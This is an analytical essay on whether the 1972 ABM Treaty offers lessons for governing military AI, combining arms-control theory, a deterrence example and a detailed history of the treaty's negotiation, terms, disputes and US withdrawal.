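# Do the successes of nuclear arms control, such as the ABM Treaty, hold lessons for governing military AI?

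## Arms control, military AI and what it means for a lesson to transfer

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty was a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union that barred nationwide defences against long-range ballistic missiles. It lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. The two governments were Cold War enemies with thousands of nuclear weapons between them, and both were working on missile defences when they signed the treaty. Some people who want to limit armed forces' use of artificial intelligence now cite it as a precedent. Does an agreement between two rivals on missile defences show how to limit military AI?

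### Forms of arms control

Arms control means agreements between states that limit the development, testing, possession, deployment or use of weapons. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, sort these agreements by the stage of a weapon's life at which they apply. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty applies earliest, since it aims to prevent access to the technology behind the weapon. The bans on land mines and cluster munitions forbid states to develop, produce or stockpile the weapons but don't restrict the underlying technology. Other treaties let states build a weapon but cap the number, as New START did for American and Russian nuclear warheads until it expired in February 2026. Still others restrict the use of weapons in war, such as the ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently, which has held so far.

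States can also restrain themselves without a treaty. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, note that both superpowers refrained from deploying anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs during the Cold War under a tacit understanding. They argue that legal status makes little difference to whether an agreement lasts, and that states comply mainly because they fear a rival will answer a violation in kind.

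Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, concede that it may be too early for arms control on AI, because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. They point to confidence-building measures as a Cold War tool that governments could use in the meantime. These measures, such as notification or dialogue, reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons.

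Governments can want different things from the same agreement. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims: disarmament, stability (limiting the weapons that make war more likely) and advantage (holding a dangerous rival back). Supporters of the ABM Treaty had all three in mind at one time or another, so anyone who calls the treaty a success has to specify which aim it achieved.

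### Deterrence, and how a defence can make war more likely

Deterrence means convincing a potential attacker that the losses from an attack would outweigh the gains. A state can do this by making the attack likely to fail or by threatening retaliation the attacker could not bear. American nuclear strategy has relied mostly on retaliation. NIPP (2025), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy in the United States, describes the country's historical position as deliberately leaving its own territory vulnerable to attack by large nuclear rivals. When a rival is equally exposed, the two are mutually vulnerable, meaning each can devastate the other even after absorbing a first strike.

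An example with invented numbers shows why a country might leave its own cities undefended. Countries A and B have 100 missiles each, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 90 of the other's missiles on the ground. Neither has any defence. If A attacks, B fires its ten surviving missiles and A loses ten cities. Hardly any quarrel is worth that, so A holds back, and B holds back for the same reason.

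Now suppose A builds a defence that can shoot down ten incoming missiles. The defence is nearly useless against an all-out attack by B, because 90 of B's 100 missiles still get through. But if A strikes first, B has only ten missiles left to fire and the defence stops them all. A could now start a war and come out of it undamaged, even if that wasn't why it built the defence. B's leaders know this, so in a crisis they have a reason to fire all 100 missiles before A can destroy them. A's leaders, expecting this, have a reason to fire sooner. In quieter times, B will build more missiles. It would need 200 to get back to where it started, because 20 would then survive a first strike and ten of those would get past the defence. A could respond with more interceptors.

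Strategists call B's position in the crisis "use them or lose them". A's defence has upset strategic stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first or by racing to build more weapons. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, notes that the term can also mean the absence of armed conflict between nuclear states, or even harmonious relations in general, but argues for keeping it narrow. On Acton's account, the rush to fire and the arms race both come from a state's fear that its rival might use nuclear weapons first, and differ mainly in how long the response takes. Launching missiles takes minutes, putting forces on alert takes hours or days, and building new missiles takes years. Acton's examples include the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because he had learned that Washington had examined a first-strike plan the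 summer before.

The example assumes that the defence works and that leaders reason only from missile counts. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, disputes both assumptions. Few American experts expected the Soviet defence system of the 1960s to be effective, and the United States had cheaper ways to offset it than a treaty. Gavin also finds little evidence that surprise attacks, accidents or arms races, driven mainly by military considerations, have been the primary causes of modern wars, and concludes that states' aims matter more than their weapons. Acton would accept part of this, since he presents instability as one of several paths to nuclear war. Peters (2026), in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, rejects mutual vulnerability altogether for the present day. Peters argues that any two of three nuclear peers could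 combine against the third and gain the upper hand in a first strike, so the United States should build missile defences. Even people thinking only about nuclear weapons therefore disagree about mutual vulnerability, the idea at the centre of the ABM Treaty.

AI could produce the same instability without a missile shield. In their *Introduction* to a set of essays on emerging technologies, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) describe how AI-enabled surveillance, together with swarms of long-range autonomous craft and very fast munitions, could put even mobile missiles and submarines at some additional risk. In the example, fewer than ten of B's missiles would then survive, which has much the same effect as giving A more interceptors. Trinkunas and Lin suggest that AI that sifts data well in a crisis could also help leaders avoid misreading each other.

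### What military AI covers

Military AI is AI that armed forces use, and its uses range from the mundane to the catastrophic. A logistics program might predict which aircraft parts are about to wear out, so that spares arrive in time. Fujimoto and Benz describe contractors' targeting software that proposes "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Autonomous weapons go further. Once launched, an autonomous drone picks out and attacks a target with no further human decision.

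Nuclear command is the most sensitive case. The Pentagon's strategy for connecting its command systems, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, relies on AI to organise and analyse incoming information for commanders. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to bring nuclear command, control and communications into the same plan. AI in such a system could do harm even without the power to launch a weapon, because a false or invented warning might mislead the people who have that power.

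"A treaty on military AI" could therefore mean many things. It might ban weapons that attack people without human approval, or commit governments to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch decisions. It might cap the computation used to train military models, or only require states to tell each other about accidents. A state that wanted one of these could easily oppose the rest, and inspectors would need to look for something different in each case.

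Scharre and Lamberth point out that a ban on all military AI would lack the clarity of a ban on all poison gas, because people disagree about what counts as AI. They compare a rule of "No AI" to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization". States in that period instead regulated particular products of industry, including submarines, aircraft, gas and expanding bullets, with mixed results. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible, but that limits on specific uses may be possible.

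The phrase "arms control" can also be applied too broadly. Fujimoto and Benz define military AI arms control as diplomatic frameworks that limit dangerous applications. They give as a prominent example "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a proposal in which states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Whatever its merits, this proposal is deterrence and contains no agreement, so the ABM Treaty is a poor precedent for it.

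### What a historical case can supply

Transfer means using a finding about one case of arms control to guide action in another. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, reports that some commentators find the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI a useful guide to competition between great powers, while others say it distracts from the new rules that AI needs. The two camps are often talking about different kinds of lesson. A historical case can supply a policy to copy, a causal claim, a warning or a method, and some of these require the old and new cases to be more alike than others do.

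Copying a policy requires the most similarity between the two cases. Copying the ABM Treaty would mean two governments naming a class of AI system and allowing each other a small, fixed number of them. Both sides would have to be able to define and count those systems, and AI differs from missiles in this respect. A more common proposal is an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that most of those examining this proposal stress its limits. The agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules, and software is harder to monitor than nuclear material.

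*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) makes a causal claim about the ABM Treaty, that an American epistemic community played a key role in helping to produce agreement. An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share causal beliefs, values, standards of evidence and a policy aim. In Adler's account, these experts developed the theory of nuclear arms control, the American government adopted it as its basis for negotiation, and the ideas spread to the Soviet side. *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (Maas, 2019) applies the claim to AI. This doesn't require AI to resemble a missile, but it does require that the claim be true of 1972 and that whatever helped the experts then be present again or have a substitute. Both conditions are difficult to establish. Several of the works in Hatz's review acknowledge this kind of difficulty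 for nuclear history in general, which happened once and cannot be rerun with a single factor removed.

A warning from nuclear history can apply to AI even where the two fields differ greatly. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled nuclear raw materials and all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it. According to one of the studies Hatz reviews, Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. A government that leads in AI and proposes rules that would freeze its lead can expect a similar response. Hatz thinks differences between the two cases can also provide warnings, because it is useful to know that a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI.

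A method is a way of doing part of the work of arms control, such as checking compliance. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) looks for useful methods in nuclear verification, which states have practised for more than fifty years under more than a dozen agreements. Inspectors under an AI treaty might learn from that experience even if the treaty limited quite different things for different reasons.

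Hatz's list of what the comparison offers differs slightly. It includes concepts, such as deterrence and stability, and a wider sense of what governments might consider, given that serious officials once proposed international control of atomic energy. With either list, an objection to one kind of lesson may not apply to the others. For example, nobody can count AI systems as they count missile sites, which is a strong argument against copying the ABM Treaty's terms but doesn't affect whether Adler is right about the experts.

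### External context and internal factors

Explanations of the ABM Treaty credit different causes. One is external context, meaning the conditions that advocates of an agreement cannot set, such as the balance of power, relations between rivals and the state of technology. This includes the number of nuclear powers, so Peters's argument about a third peer matters to anyone who cites a treaty between two. It also includes the political relationship that Gavin puts ahead of any limit on weapons. In *What History Can Teach*, Cameron (2020) similarly urges leaders to make arms control part of a wider political accommodation.

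Internal factors are those advocates can change themselves: their ideas, organisation, access to officials and technical preparation. Adler's experts had a worked-out theory, and their government adopted it. Scharre and Lamberth mean such factors when they write that small steps now could lay the groundwork for agreements that become possible later, "under the right conditions".

The boundary depends on who is acting and over what period. A diplomat has to take the state of technology as given, but an engineer can change it by finding a way to inspect a data centre without exposing its secrets. Ideas can also cross the boundary over time. A theory that a few academics held in 1960 could be one that both governments took for granted a decade later.

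Sceptics argue that the external circumstances of the early 1970s produced the ABM Treaty, and that advocates who imitate its makers without those circumstances will fail. Their opponents reply that favourable circumstances only make an agreement possible, and that producing one takes people with ideas, contacts and technical answers already prepared. The sceptics therefore think the treaty has little to teach anyone who wants to limit military AI before relations between the great powers improve, while their opponents think this preparation has to happen before then.

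## How the ABM Treaty was made, kept and abandoned

The history of the ABM Treaty runs from 1967, when the Soviet Union turned down an American offer to negotiate, to 2002, when the United States withdrew over Russian objections. Any explanation of the treaty, whether it stresses circumstances or preparation, has to fit what happened over that period.

### An American offer and a Soviet refusal

Missile defences in the 1960s used radar to track an incoming warhead, then exploded a nuclear-armed interceptor near it. American presidents had funded research on such systems since the late 1950s. In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union began to build one around Moscow. *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago* (Burr, 2000) describes how the Joint Chiefs of Staff and hawks in Congress then pressed President Lyndon Johnson to build one too. Johnson's scientific advisers had argued against this in 1965 because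 they expected the Soviet Union to respond with more missiles and with decoys to fool the radars. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, accepted their reasoning.

Johnson also wanted to limit missile defences because he was already paying for the Vietnam War and a large domestic programme. But he feared that conservatives would punish him politically if he limited American defences alone. The historian John Maurer explains in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that a treaty would spare Johnson the expense while binding the Soviet Union too.

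Johnson and McNamara put the idea to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* records Johnson repeatedly asking when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives. Kosygin replied that offensive weapons were the real source of tension, and that the wars in Vietnam and the Middle East should come first. He was also shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones, and complained of a "commercial approach". But the price difference was central to the American case, because if an attacker can add warheads for less than a defender pays to stop them, building defences only encourages the attacker to add more. The National Security Archive (2021), a research institute that publishes declassified records, describes Kosygin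 as "bemused" by McNamara's explanation.

In September 1967 McNamara gave a speech on why missile defences were destabilising, and ended it by announcing that the United States would build one. He justified the system, a light one called Sentinel, as a defence against missiles China might have in future. McNamara had a worked-out theory and the president's full support, but these were not enough to start a negotiation in 1967. Moscow agreed to Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) only in 1968, when Johnson was about to leave office.

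### Safeguard and the Senate

Richard Nixon, who became president in January 1969, wanted a missile defence. In March he announced Safeguard, a reworked version of Sentinel with 12 sites across the country. The U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1971* (1973) lists Safeguard's official aims as protecting American land-based missiles from a Soviet strike, the population from a small Chinese attack, and the country from an accidental launch.

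Nixon's officials disagreed about what Safeguard was for. According to Maurer, Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, and his deputy, David Packard, saw missile defence as a field in which American electronics and computing would eventually outclass anything the Soviet Union could build. William Rogers, the secretary of state, and Gerard Smith, head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted to ban such defences because they thought any deployment would upset the balance. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, was somewhere in between. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) summarises a memo of May 1969 in which Kissinger told Nixon that a ban was probably against American interests because it would leave the Soviet Union better able to retaliate after an American first strike. Supporters of a ban wanted it for that same reason.

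Many senators doubted that such a complex system would work or feared it would speed up the arms race, and the Vietnam War had turned some of them against new military programmes. Science advisers to earlier presidents opposed Safeguard in public. Nixon's own science advisers were just as critical in private. Kissinger wrote on an aide's memo about one of their reports that "we must get PSAC out of strategy", meaning the President's Science Advisory Committee. By January 1971 Kissinger's staff had an estimate that, on a pessimistic view of the Soviet threat in 1979, a four-site Safeguard would save only about ten more Minuteman missiles than no defence at all.

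On 6 August 1969, the Senate split 50-50 on an amendment by Margaret Chase Smith, a Republican from Maine, to stop all spending on Safeguard, including research. The roll-call archive Voteview lists the vote as *Key Vote 91st Congress > Senate > Vote 54* (1969). An amendment needs a majority, so this one had already failed when Vice President Spiro Agnew added his vote, as Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style* pointed out. Historians nonetheless often write that he saved the programme by breaking the tie. A second amendment, which allowed research but barred deployment, lost by 49 to 51 on the same day, according to Voteview. Safeguard survived, but the administration now knew how little support the programme had.

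### How the Pentagon came to want low limits

The votes changed what the Pentagon wanted from the talks. Maurer finds that by the autumn of 1969 Laird and Packard no longer expected Congress to pay for 12 sites in the near future. If the United States was going to have only two sites, they wanted a treaty that would limit the Soviet Union to two as well. So officials who believed in missile defence began to ask for nearly the same limits as officials who wanted to ban it.

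Packard still supported a larger system, however. Kissinger (1970), in *FY 71 Safeguard ABM Deployment Decision*, reports that Packard wrote in early January 1970 urging approval of the full second phase of Safeguard, with construction of two more sites and preparatory work on another three. The Pentagon was asking Congress for more sites while preparing to accept fewer in the talks.

In March 1970, Nixon ordered officials to prepare four negotiating options (Kissinger, 1970, *National Security Decision Memorandum 49*). One allowed defences at the Safeguard level, and two allowed either none or a single site around each capital. The American delegation offered the capital-only limit in April. Burr suspects that Nixon and Kissinger expected Moscow to refuse, which would have strengthened their case to Congress for more sites. But the Soviet delegation showed interest straight away. Laird worried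 that the news would leak, because senators were unlikely to fund a large system once they knew that Moscow would accept a tiny one.

The offer suited the Soviet Union because it let the country keep the system it was already building. Soviet thinking had also changed since Glassboro. In November 1969 the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, told the Americans that missile defences should be curbed, and that even a thin system might grow into one that made a first strike easier. McNamara had told Kosygin much the same two years before. In 1970 the Central Intelligence Agency noticed that the Soviet Union had scaled back its plans for the Moscow system, probably because a determined attack could overwhelm it or exhaust its interceptors. Historians disagree about how much of the change in Soviet thinking came from American experts' ideas and how much from fears the two superpowers shared.

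### Two years of unequal demands

American negotiators spent much of the next two years trying to back out of their own offer. In August 1970 the Senate voted 52 to 47 against an amendment to cut $322.2 million for additional Safeguard sites, according to Voteview. Laird and Packard now thought Congress might pay for four sites if they defended missile fields rather than cities. In March 1971 Gerard Smith proposed that the United States have four sites and the Soviet Union one.

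Smith's delegation already thought Moscow would never accept this proposal. The Soviets found it absurd and asked why the Americans wouldn't keep to the capital-only limit. In the summer the United States came down to three American sites to one Soviet site, and then to two to one. Kissinger admitted privately in August that he had "no military rationale for the missile sites". He wanted to keep the demand because it put pressure on Moscow and because the administration had asked Congress for the sites.

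The Pentagon then proposed placing thousands of short-range interceptors, with hundreds of radars, beside American missile silos, while the Soviet Union would still have only its Moscow site. Nixon refused. By then he and Kissinger had concluded that the Soviet Union would accept only equal numbers.

Kissinger had meanwhile been meeting the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in secret. Their talks led to Nixon's announcement on 20 May 1971 that the two governments would negotiate a treaty on missile defences alongside a more limited agreement on offensive missiles. Cameron links the timing to Nixon's need for a success, since he had made little progress on Vietnam and none yet with China. Burr gives the official delegations more credit than Kissinger did, because they worked out the treaty's text word by word.

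Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. They also signed the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of each side's long-range missile launchers for five years. The U.S. Army's *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty* reports that the Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2. The two opponents thought it immoral to give up a way to protect Americans from nuclear attack.

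Officials later argued that Safeguard had been worth funding as a bargaining chip. This argument has some merit, because Moscow wanted limits on American defences badly enough to accept a freeze on its own missile launchers, which it had been adding quickly. The demand for extra sites is harder to defend because it won no lasting advantage. The final treaty gave both sides the same number of sites.

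### What the treaty allowed and forbade

Article I of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (full text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists) contains the central promise that neither country would build a missile defence of its whole territory or lay the base for one. Each country could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Each area could have up to 100 interceptors, and the two had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they couldn't merge into a regional shield. Both countries had over a thousand ICBMs, so 100 interceptors could do little against a full attack.

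Nixon and Brezhnev cut the allowance to one area per country in the 1974 *Protocol to the Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow and the United States kept a missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota, but Congress soon closed the American site, which has been inactive since 1976. According to Burr, this was the first time Congress had ended a nuclear weapons programme on its own initiative.

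A state might have kept to these numbers while preparing to exceed them quickly. Article V therefore forbade both sides to develop, test or deploy missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. It also banned launchers that could fire several interceptors at once or reload rapidly. Article VI forbade both sides to give weapons built for other purposes, such as anti-aircraft missiles, the ability to stop long-range ballistic missiles, or to test them in that role.

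Radars needed separate rules because they took years to build, and a country that already had a network of suitable radars could add interceptors comparatively fast. The accompanying *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) measured a radar's capability by multiplying its average power in watts by the area of its antenna in square metres. The limit for large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, was three million. A radar with an average power of 30,000 watts and an antenna of 100 square metres would be exactly at the limit, so doubling the antenna's area would require halving the power.

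The treaty allowed larger radars for tracking objects in space or helping to verify compliance. Early-warning radars, which detect an attack but don't guide interceptors, could also exceed the limit, but new ones had to be on the edge of the country and face outward. There they could detect incoming missiles but were not well placed to direct a defence of the interior.

The treaty had no inspectors. Each side watched the other through "national technical means", chiefly photographic satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. Gerard Smith's camp had pointed out that a complete ban would be easier to check, because any test would then be a violation. The Pentagon preferred to keep the right to test, even at a higher risk of Soviet cheating.

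Article XIII set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where officials from both countries could raise suspicions privately and settle ambiguous points. One was the phrase "tested in an ABM mode", on which several of the bans depended. In 1972 the United States had published its own examples of such tests, including firing an interceptor at a target that moved like a long-range missile. The commission produced an agreed statement on the phrase in 1978, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Standing Consultative Commission* shows. The commission also decided that a country opening a new test range must notify the other within thirty days of starting construction.

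The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. Before signing, the United States said it might have grounds to leave if the two sides failed to agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years. They reached no such agreement in that time, but the United States stayed in the treaty. At the first five-year review, in 1977, both governments said that the treaty still served their security.

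### One text, three purposes

Maurer traces the three aims of the treaty's supporters to different beliefs about what causes war, and shows that each belief has its own time span.

| Aim | What its supporters think causes war | Time span | What they saw in the ABM Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Weapons that reward striking first | Immediate and permanent | A lasting limit on a dangerous technology |
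| Advantage | Aggressive states | Temporary, until conditions change | A check on Soviet defences while American research continued |
| Disarmament | Arms industries and militaristic cultures | Long and gradual | A first step towards deep cuts in nuclear weapons |

Smith and Rogers got their limits at once. Laird and Packard got terms that would matter later, which allowed the United States to keep a working site, continue testing at agreed ranges, research new kinds of defence and withdraw from the treaty. Pentagon and White House officials insisted on the withdrawal clause, which Smith's camp and the Soviet delegation had both called unnecessary. Supporters of disarmament took up the treaty as a cause mainly in the 1980s, arguing that neither side would make deep cuts in its missiles if the other might build a defence against those that remained.

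Maurer argues that the treaty lasted because people with opposed aims could all support it, each expecting to benefit at a different time. The American documents bear this out fairly well, though the camps were less clearly divided than the table suggests. In 1971 the delegation asked Washington whether the treaty should also cover future technologies, such as lasers. The Joint Chiefs opposed any restriction. Packard, whom Maurer presents as a champion of American advantage, supported one, and Burr thinks his position may have decided the matter. Some State Department officials sided with the military.

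Maurer also suggests that the American withdrawal in 2001 was in some ways the natural result of the treaty's founding principles, because supporters of advantage had always meant the treaty to be temporary. Laird and Packard did keep open the possibility of withdrawal. But they had accepted low limits because Congress left them little choice, and they spent 1971 trying to undo those limits, so the withdrawal thirty years later can hardly be called their plan.

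The Soviet side of this history is much less well documented, and Maurer notes that the evidence on Soviet motives is limited and mixed. Semenov's statements show what Moscow wanted the Americans to hear. They fit equally well with a wish for stability and a wish to stop a rival that was ahead in electronics.

### A Siberian radar and a plan for space

The Soviet Union committed the most serious violation. In 1983 American intelligence found a large phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. Article VI prohibited early-warning radars in such positions. Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which would have made it legal. The same equipment could do either job, so the argument was about the radar's location and direction. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister,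 Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it.

Satellites found the radar without help from inspectors, which shows that the monitoring could work. Getting the radar removed took much longer, because the consultative commission could discuss a violation but had no power to end one. Moscow gave way only once Mikhail Gorbachev's government wanted better relations with the West. In a 2021 brief for CSBA, an American defence think tank, Eric Edelman describes the Soviet decision to put its compliance record in order as a prerequisite for the arms agreements that followed. The official American narrative that accompanies the treaty text omits Krasnoyarsk and gives a more favourable account, in which the Soviet activity stopped or further information settled the matter whenever the United States raised a concern.

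The United States, meanwhile, was trying to loosen the treaty by reinterpreting it. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a defence against ballistic missiles that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Parts of it would be in space and might use lasers. Article V forbade even testing space-based defences. But Article II defined a missile defence as a system "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars, so the administration's lawyers argued that Article V covered only those 1972 components. They said lasers came under a separate agreed statement on systems using "other physical principles", which required the two sides to discuss limits if such systems appeared. On this reading the United States could test a laser in space, although it couldn't deploy one without Soviet agreement.

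Critics replied that "currently" made the list a description of the technology of the day, and that the definition covered anything built to stop long-range missiles. The negotiating documents Burr published in 2001 support the critics. In September 1971 Gerard Smith told Semenov that the treaty had to define the whole system, or the two sides might find they had limited only launchers, interceptors and radars. Nixon had told the delegation to prevent either side from using future technology to get round the treaty. But he had also forbidden it to discuss future systems in detail, to avoid revealing American interest in them, which helps explain why people could later dispute the record.

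The permissive reading became official policy under Reagan and remained so under George H. W. Bush. Bill Clinton's administration restored the older reading. The dispute never became a crisis, because the new technologies weren't ready for serious testing before Reagan left office. The treaty survived the 1980s partly for this reason.

### The American withdrawal

By the late 1990s missile defence technology had improved and the Soviet Union was gone. Washington now worried about missiles from smaller states, and North Korea's test of a long-range rocket in August 1998 added to that worry. A defence against a handful of North Korean missiles would have been useless against a full Russian attack, but Article I of the treaty banned any defence of the whole country, however limited.

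The treaty was also becoming harder to apply. It limited defences against long-range missiles but not against shorter-range ones, and the congressional research report *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation* explains that it did not define the line between the two precisely. Clinton's negotiators worked out agreements on where to draw the line. They also drew up a memorandum on which former Soviet republics would replace the Soviet Union in the treaty. Members of Congress disagreed over whether the memorandum strengthened the treaty or merely preserved an outdated one.

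Clinton tried to amend the treaty to allow a limited national defence, but Russia refused. George W. Bush, who succeeded him in 2001, did not try to argue that his plans were compatible with the treaty. On 13 December 2001 he gave the six months' notice that Article XV required, and the United States left on 13 June 2002. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* notes that construction of a site in Alaska, which the treaty had forbidden, began a few days later.

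The withdrawal was legal. The United States left because it no longer thought the limits served its interests, and Russia couldn't offer enough to change its mind. Maurer argues that the treaty ended because it lost its third group of supporters, those who had backed it to gain an advantage.

### Did the treaty succeed?

The treaty was most successful at limiting defences. For thirty years neither country built a nationwide missile defence, and for most of that time the United States had no working site. It is less certain how much of this was due to the treaty. Congress was already refusing to pay for a large American system, and Moscow had already reduced its plans. In the 1970s the treaty may mostly have recorded what both countries were going to do anyway, while assuring each that the other would do the same. By the 1990s it was clearly a constraint. Clinton asked Russia for permission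 to build a missile defence and didn't get it, and construction in Alaska began almost as soon as the treaty had lapsed.

Johnson had hoped above all to save money. The treaty probably did save some, since it ruled out the larger systems the Pentagon still wanted in 1971. But nobody can calculate the total without knowing what Congress would have approved, and Congress's record suggests it would have refused to fund much of those systems anyway. The treaty also had costs. Cameron describes how the Nixon administration pressed ahead with a new missile, a new submarine-launched missile and a new bomber, partly to win conservative and Pentagon support for the 1972 agreements.

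The governments also had a larger aim, stated in the preamble, of helping to curb the race in offensive weapons by limiting defences. Kissinger told Congress the same in June 1972. The following years offer little evidence that this worked. The United States was fitting its missiles with several warheads each, which could hit separate targets. One argument for these warheads had been that they could overwhelm a Soviet defence, but the United States kept deploying them after the treaty removed the prospect of a large one. The administration expected to have around 3,200 of these warheads by 1977. Thomas Schelling, one of the theorists behind the stability argument, complained in 1985 that negotiators had counted weapons while the race in technology went on. Burr concludes that the treaty prevented a race in defences and "may have marginally reduced" the competition in offensive forces.

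Supporters give the treaty more credit over the longer run. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), an American advocacy group, argues that it helped create the conditions for later cuts in both arsenals. This is plausible, since the cuts of the late 1980s and 1990s happened while the treaty was in force, but the arsenals also grew under it in the 1970s. The evidence from the treaty's end is mixed too. In May 2002, with the American withdrawal already under way, the United States and Russia agreed to reduce their deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each. Edelman takes this as a sign that political goodwill mattered more than the treaty. A defender of the treaty could answer that American missile defences barely existed in 2002 and that the harm came later. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented a series of new Russian nuclear weapons as a response to American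 missile defences.

The most important question about the treaty is whether it prevented a war, and that is also the question with the least evidence. The superpowers avoided nuclear war while the treaty was in force, but they had also avoided it for more than two decades before 1972, and the United States and Russia have avoided it since 2002. The treaty years included dangerous moments, such as the American nuclear alert during the Middle East war of October 1973 and the fear among some Soviet officials in the autumn of 1983 that a NATO exercise was cover for an attack. Leaders on both sides may have been calmer because neither had a missile shield, but they might have been just as cautious with a few hundred unreliable interceptors around their cities.

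## The case that the treaty's success was a product of its time

Sceptics about transfer can accept that the ABM Treaty worked for most of its thirty years. They claim that it worked because of the circumstances of the early 1970s, so people who want to limit military AI can learn little from it. Set out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The treaty needed several conditions at once. Two powers dominated world politics, their nuclear forces were roughly equal, and they were mutually vulnerable. Both worried about restless allies and about more countries getting the bomb. American leaders were also under pressure at home to spend less on weapons.
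2. Advocates of arms control created none of these conditions.
3. Military AI today lacks most of them.
4. The treaty's success therefore tells advocates little about what to do now.

The events of 1967 to 1972 give the first premise some support. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had the theory and the president's backing in 1967, but Moscow wouldn't set a date for talks. Five years later Nixon, who had wanted a missile defence, signed the treaty. In between, the Soviet Union had caught up in missile numbers, the Senate had nearly killed Safeguard, and Nixon had come to need a diplomatic success.

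The second premise is too strong. Scientists who had advised earlier presidents publicly opposed Safeguard and probably helped turn doubtful senators against it. The Vietnam War had a larger effect, however, and scientists had no control over the Soviet Union's decision to build a thousand missiles.

### What the superpowers wanted to contain

The historian James Cameron provides the best evidence that the treaty was a product of its time, although he does not draw the sceptics' conclusion. He finds it puzzling that the superpowers, if they were negotiating to make a first strike less tempting, limited the number of missile launchers but left each other free to make the missiles faster and more accurate. He concludes that the search for strategic stability does not fully explain why the talks began or how they went. In his account, American leaders used arms control to contain a series of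 threats to the two superpowers' joint dominance, and gradually found that Moscow shared many of their worries.

Nikita Khrushchev demanded in 1958 and again in 1961 that the Western powers leave Berlin, partly because he feared that a nuclear-armed West Germany might try to undo the country's division. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 eased this fear by banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which made it much harder for a country without the bomb to develop one. Around the treaty, American and Soviet officials also came to an unwritten understanding that West Berlin would be safer if West Germany did without the bomb, which it would have less reason to seek if Moscow left the city alone.

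The superpowers also feared the spread of nuclear weapons to poorer and newly independent countries. China tested a bomb in October 1964, when the CIA considered the country close to subsistence, which showed that other poor countries could do the same. By late 1966 there were signs that India might be next, and both superpowers made concessions. Washington quietly dropped a plan for a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries. Moscow accepted a permanent West German seat in NATO's nuclear consultation group. These compromises made possible the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

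By then both governments were also losing authority among their allies, and the American government was losing it at home. Nixon worried that nuclear parity had made the American promise to defend Western Europe hard to believe, and he privately called the official strategy for keeping that promise "baloney". He wanted new weapons to bargain with, but opposition to the Vietnam War made Congress unwilling to pay for them, and an agreement that capped Soviet missiles was the best deal he could get. The Interim Agreement froze land-based launchers at 1,054 on the American side and 1,618 on the Soviet side. After returning from Moscow, Nixon used the language of Thomas Schelling and other arms control theorists to tell Congress that the agreements reduced the causes of fear, though he privately shared many of his critics' doubts.

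Cameron sets out to explain why Washington kept improving its missiles. In his account, it wanted its allies to keep believing in American protection so that they wouldn't build their own bombs. The strategist Hedley Bull noted in 1976 that the agreements served a shared interest in preserving "the existing distribution of power".

But Cameron's account fits the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty better than it fits the ABM Treaty. A West German or Indian bomb would have weakened both superpowers, so both had a reason to prevent it. Limiting their own missile defences did much less to keep other countries from building one. Cameron explains the ABM Treaty mostly by Nixon's political troubles and Soviet worry about American technology. He also argues that stability was an insufficient motive, so it may still have been one motive among several.

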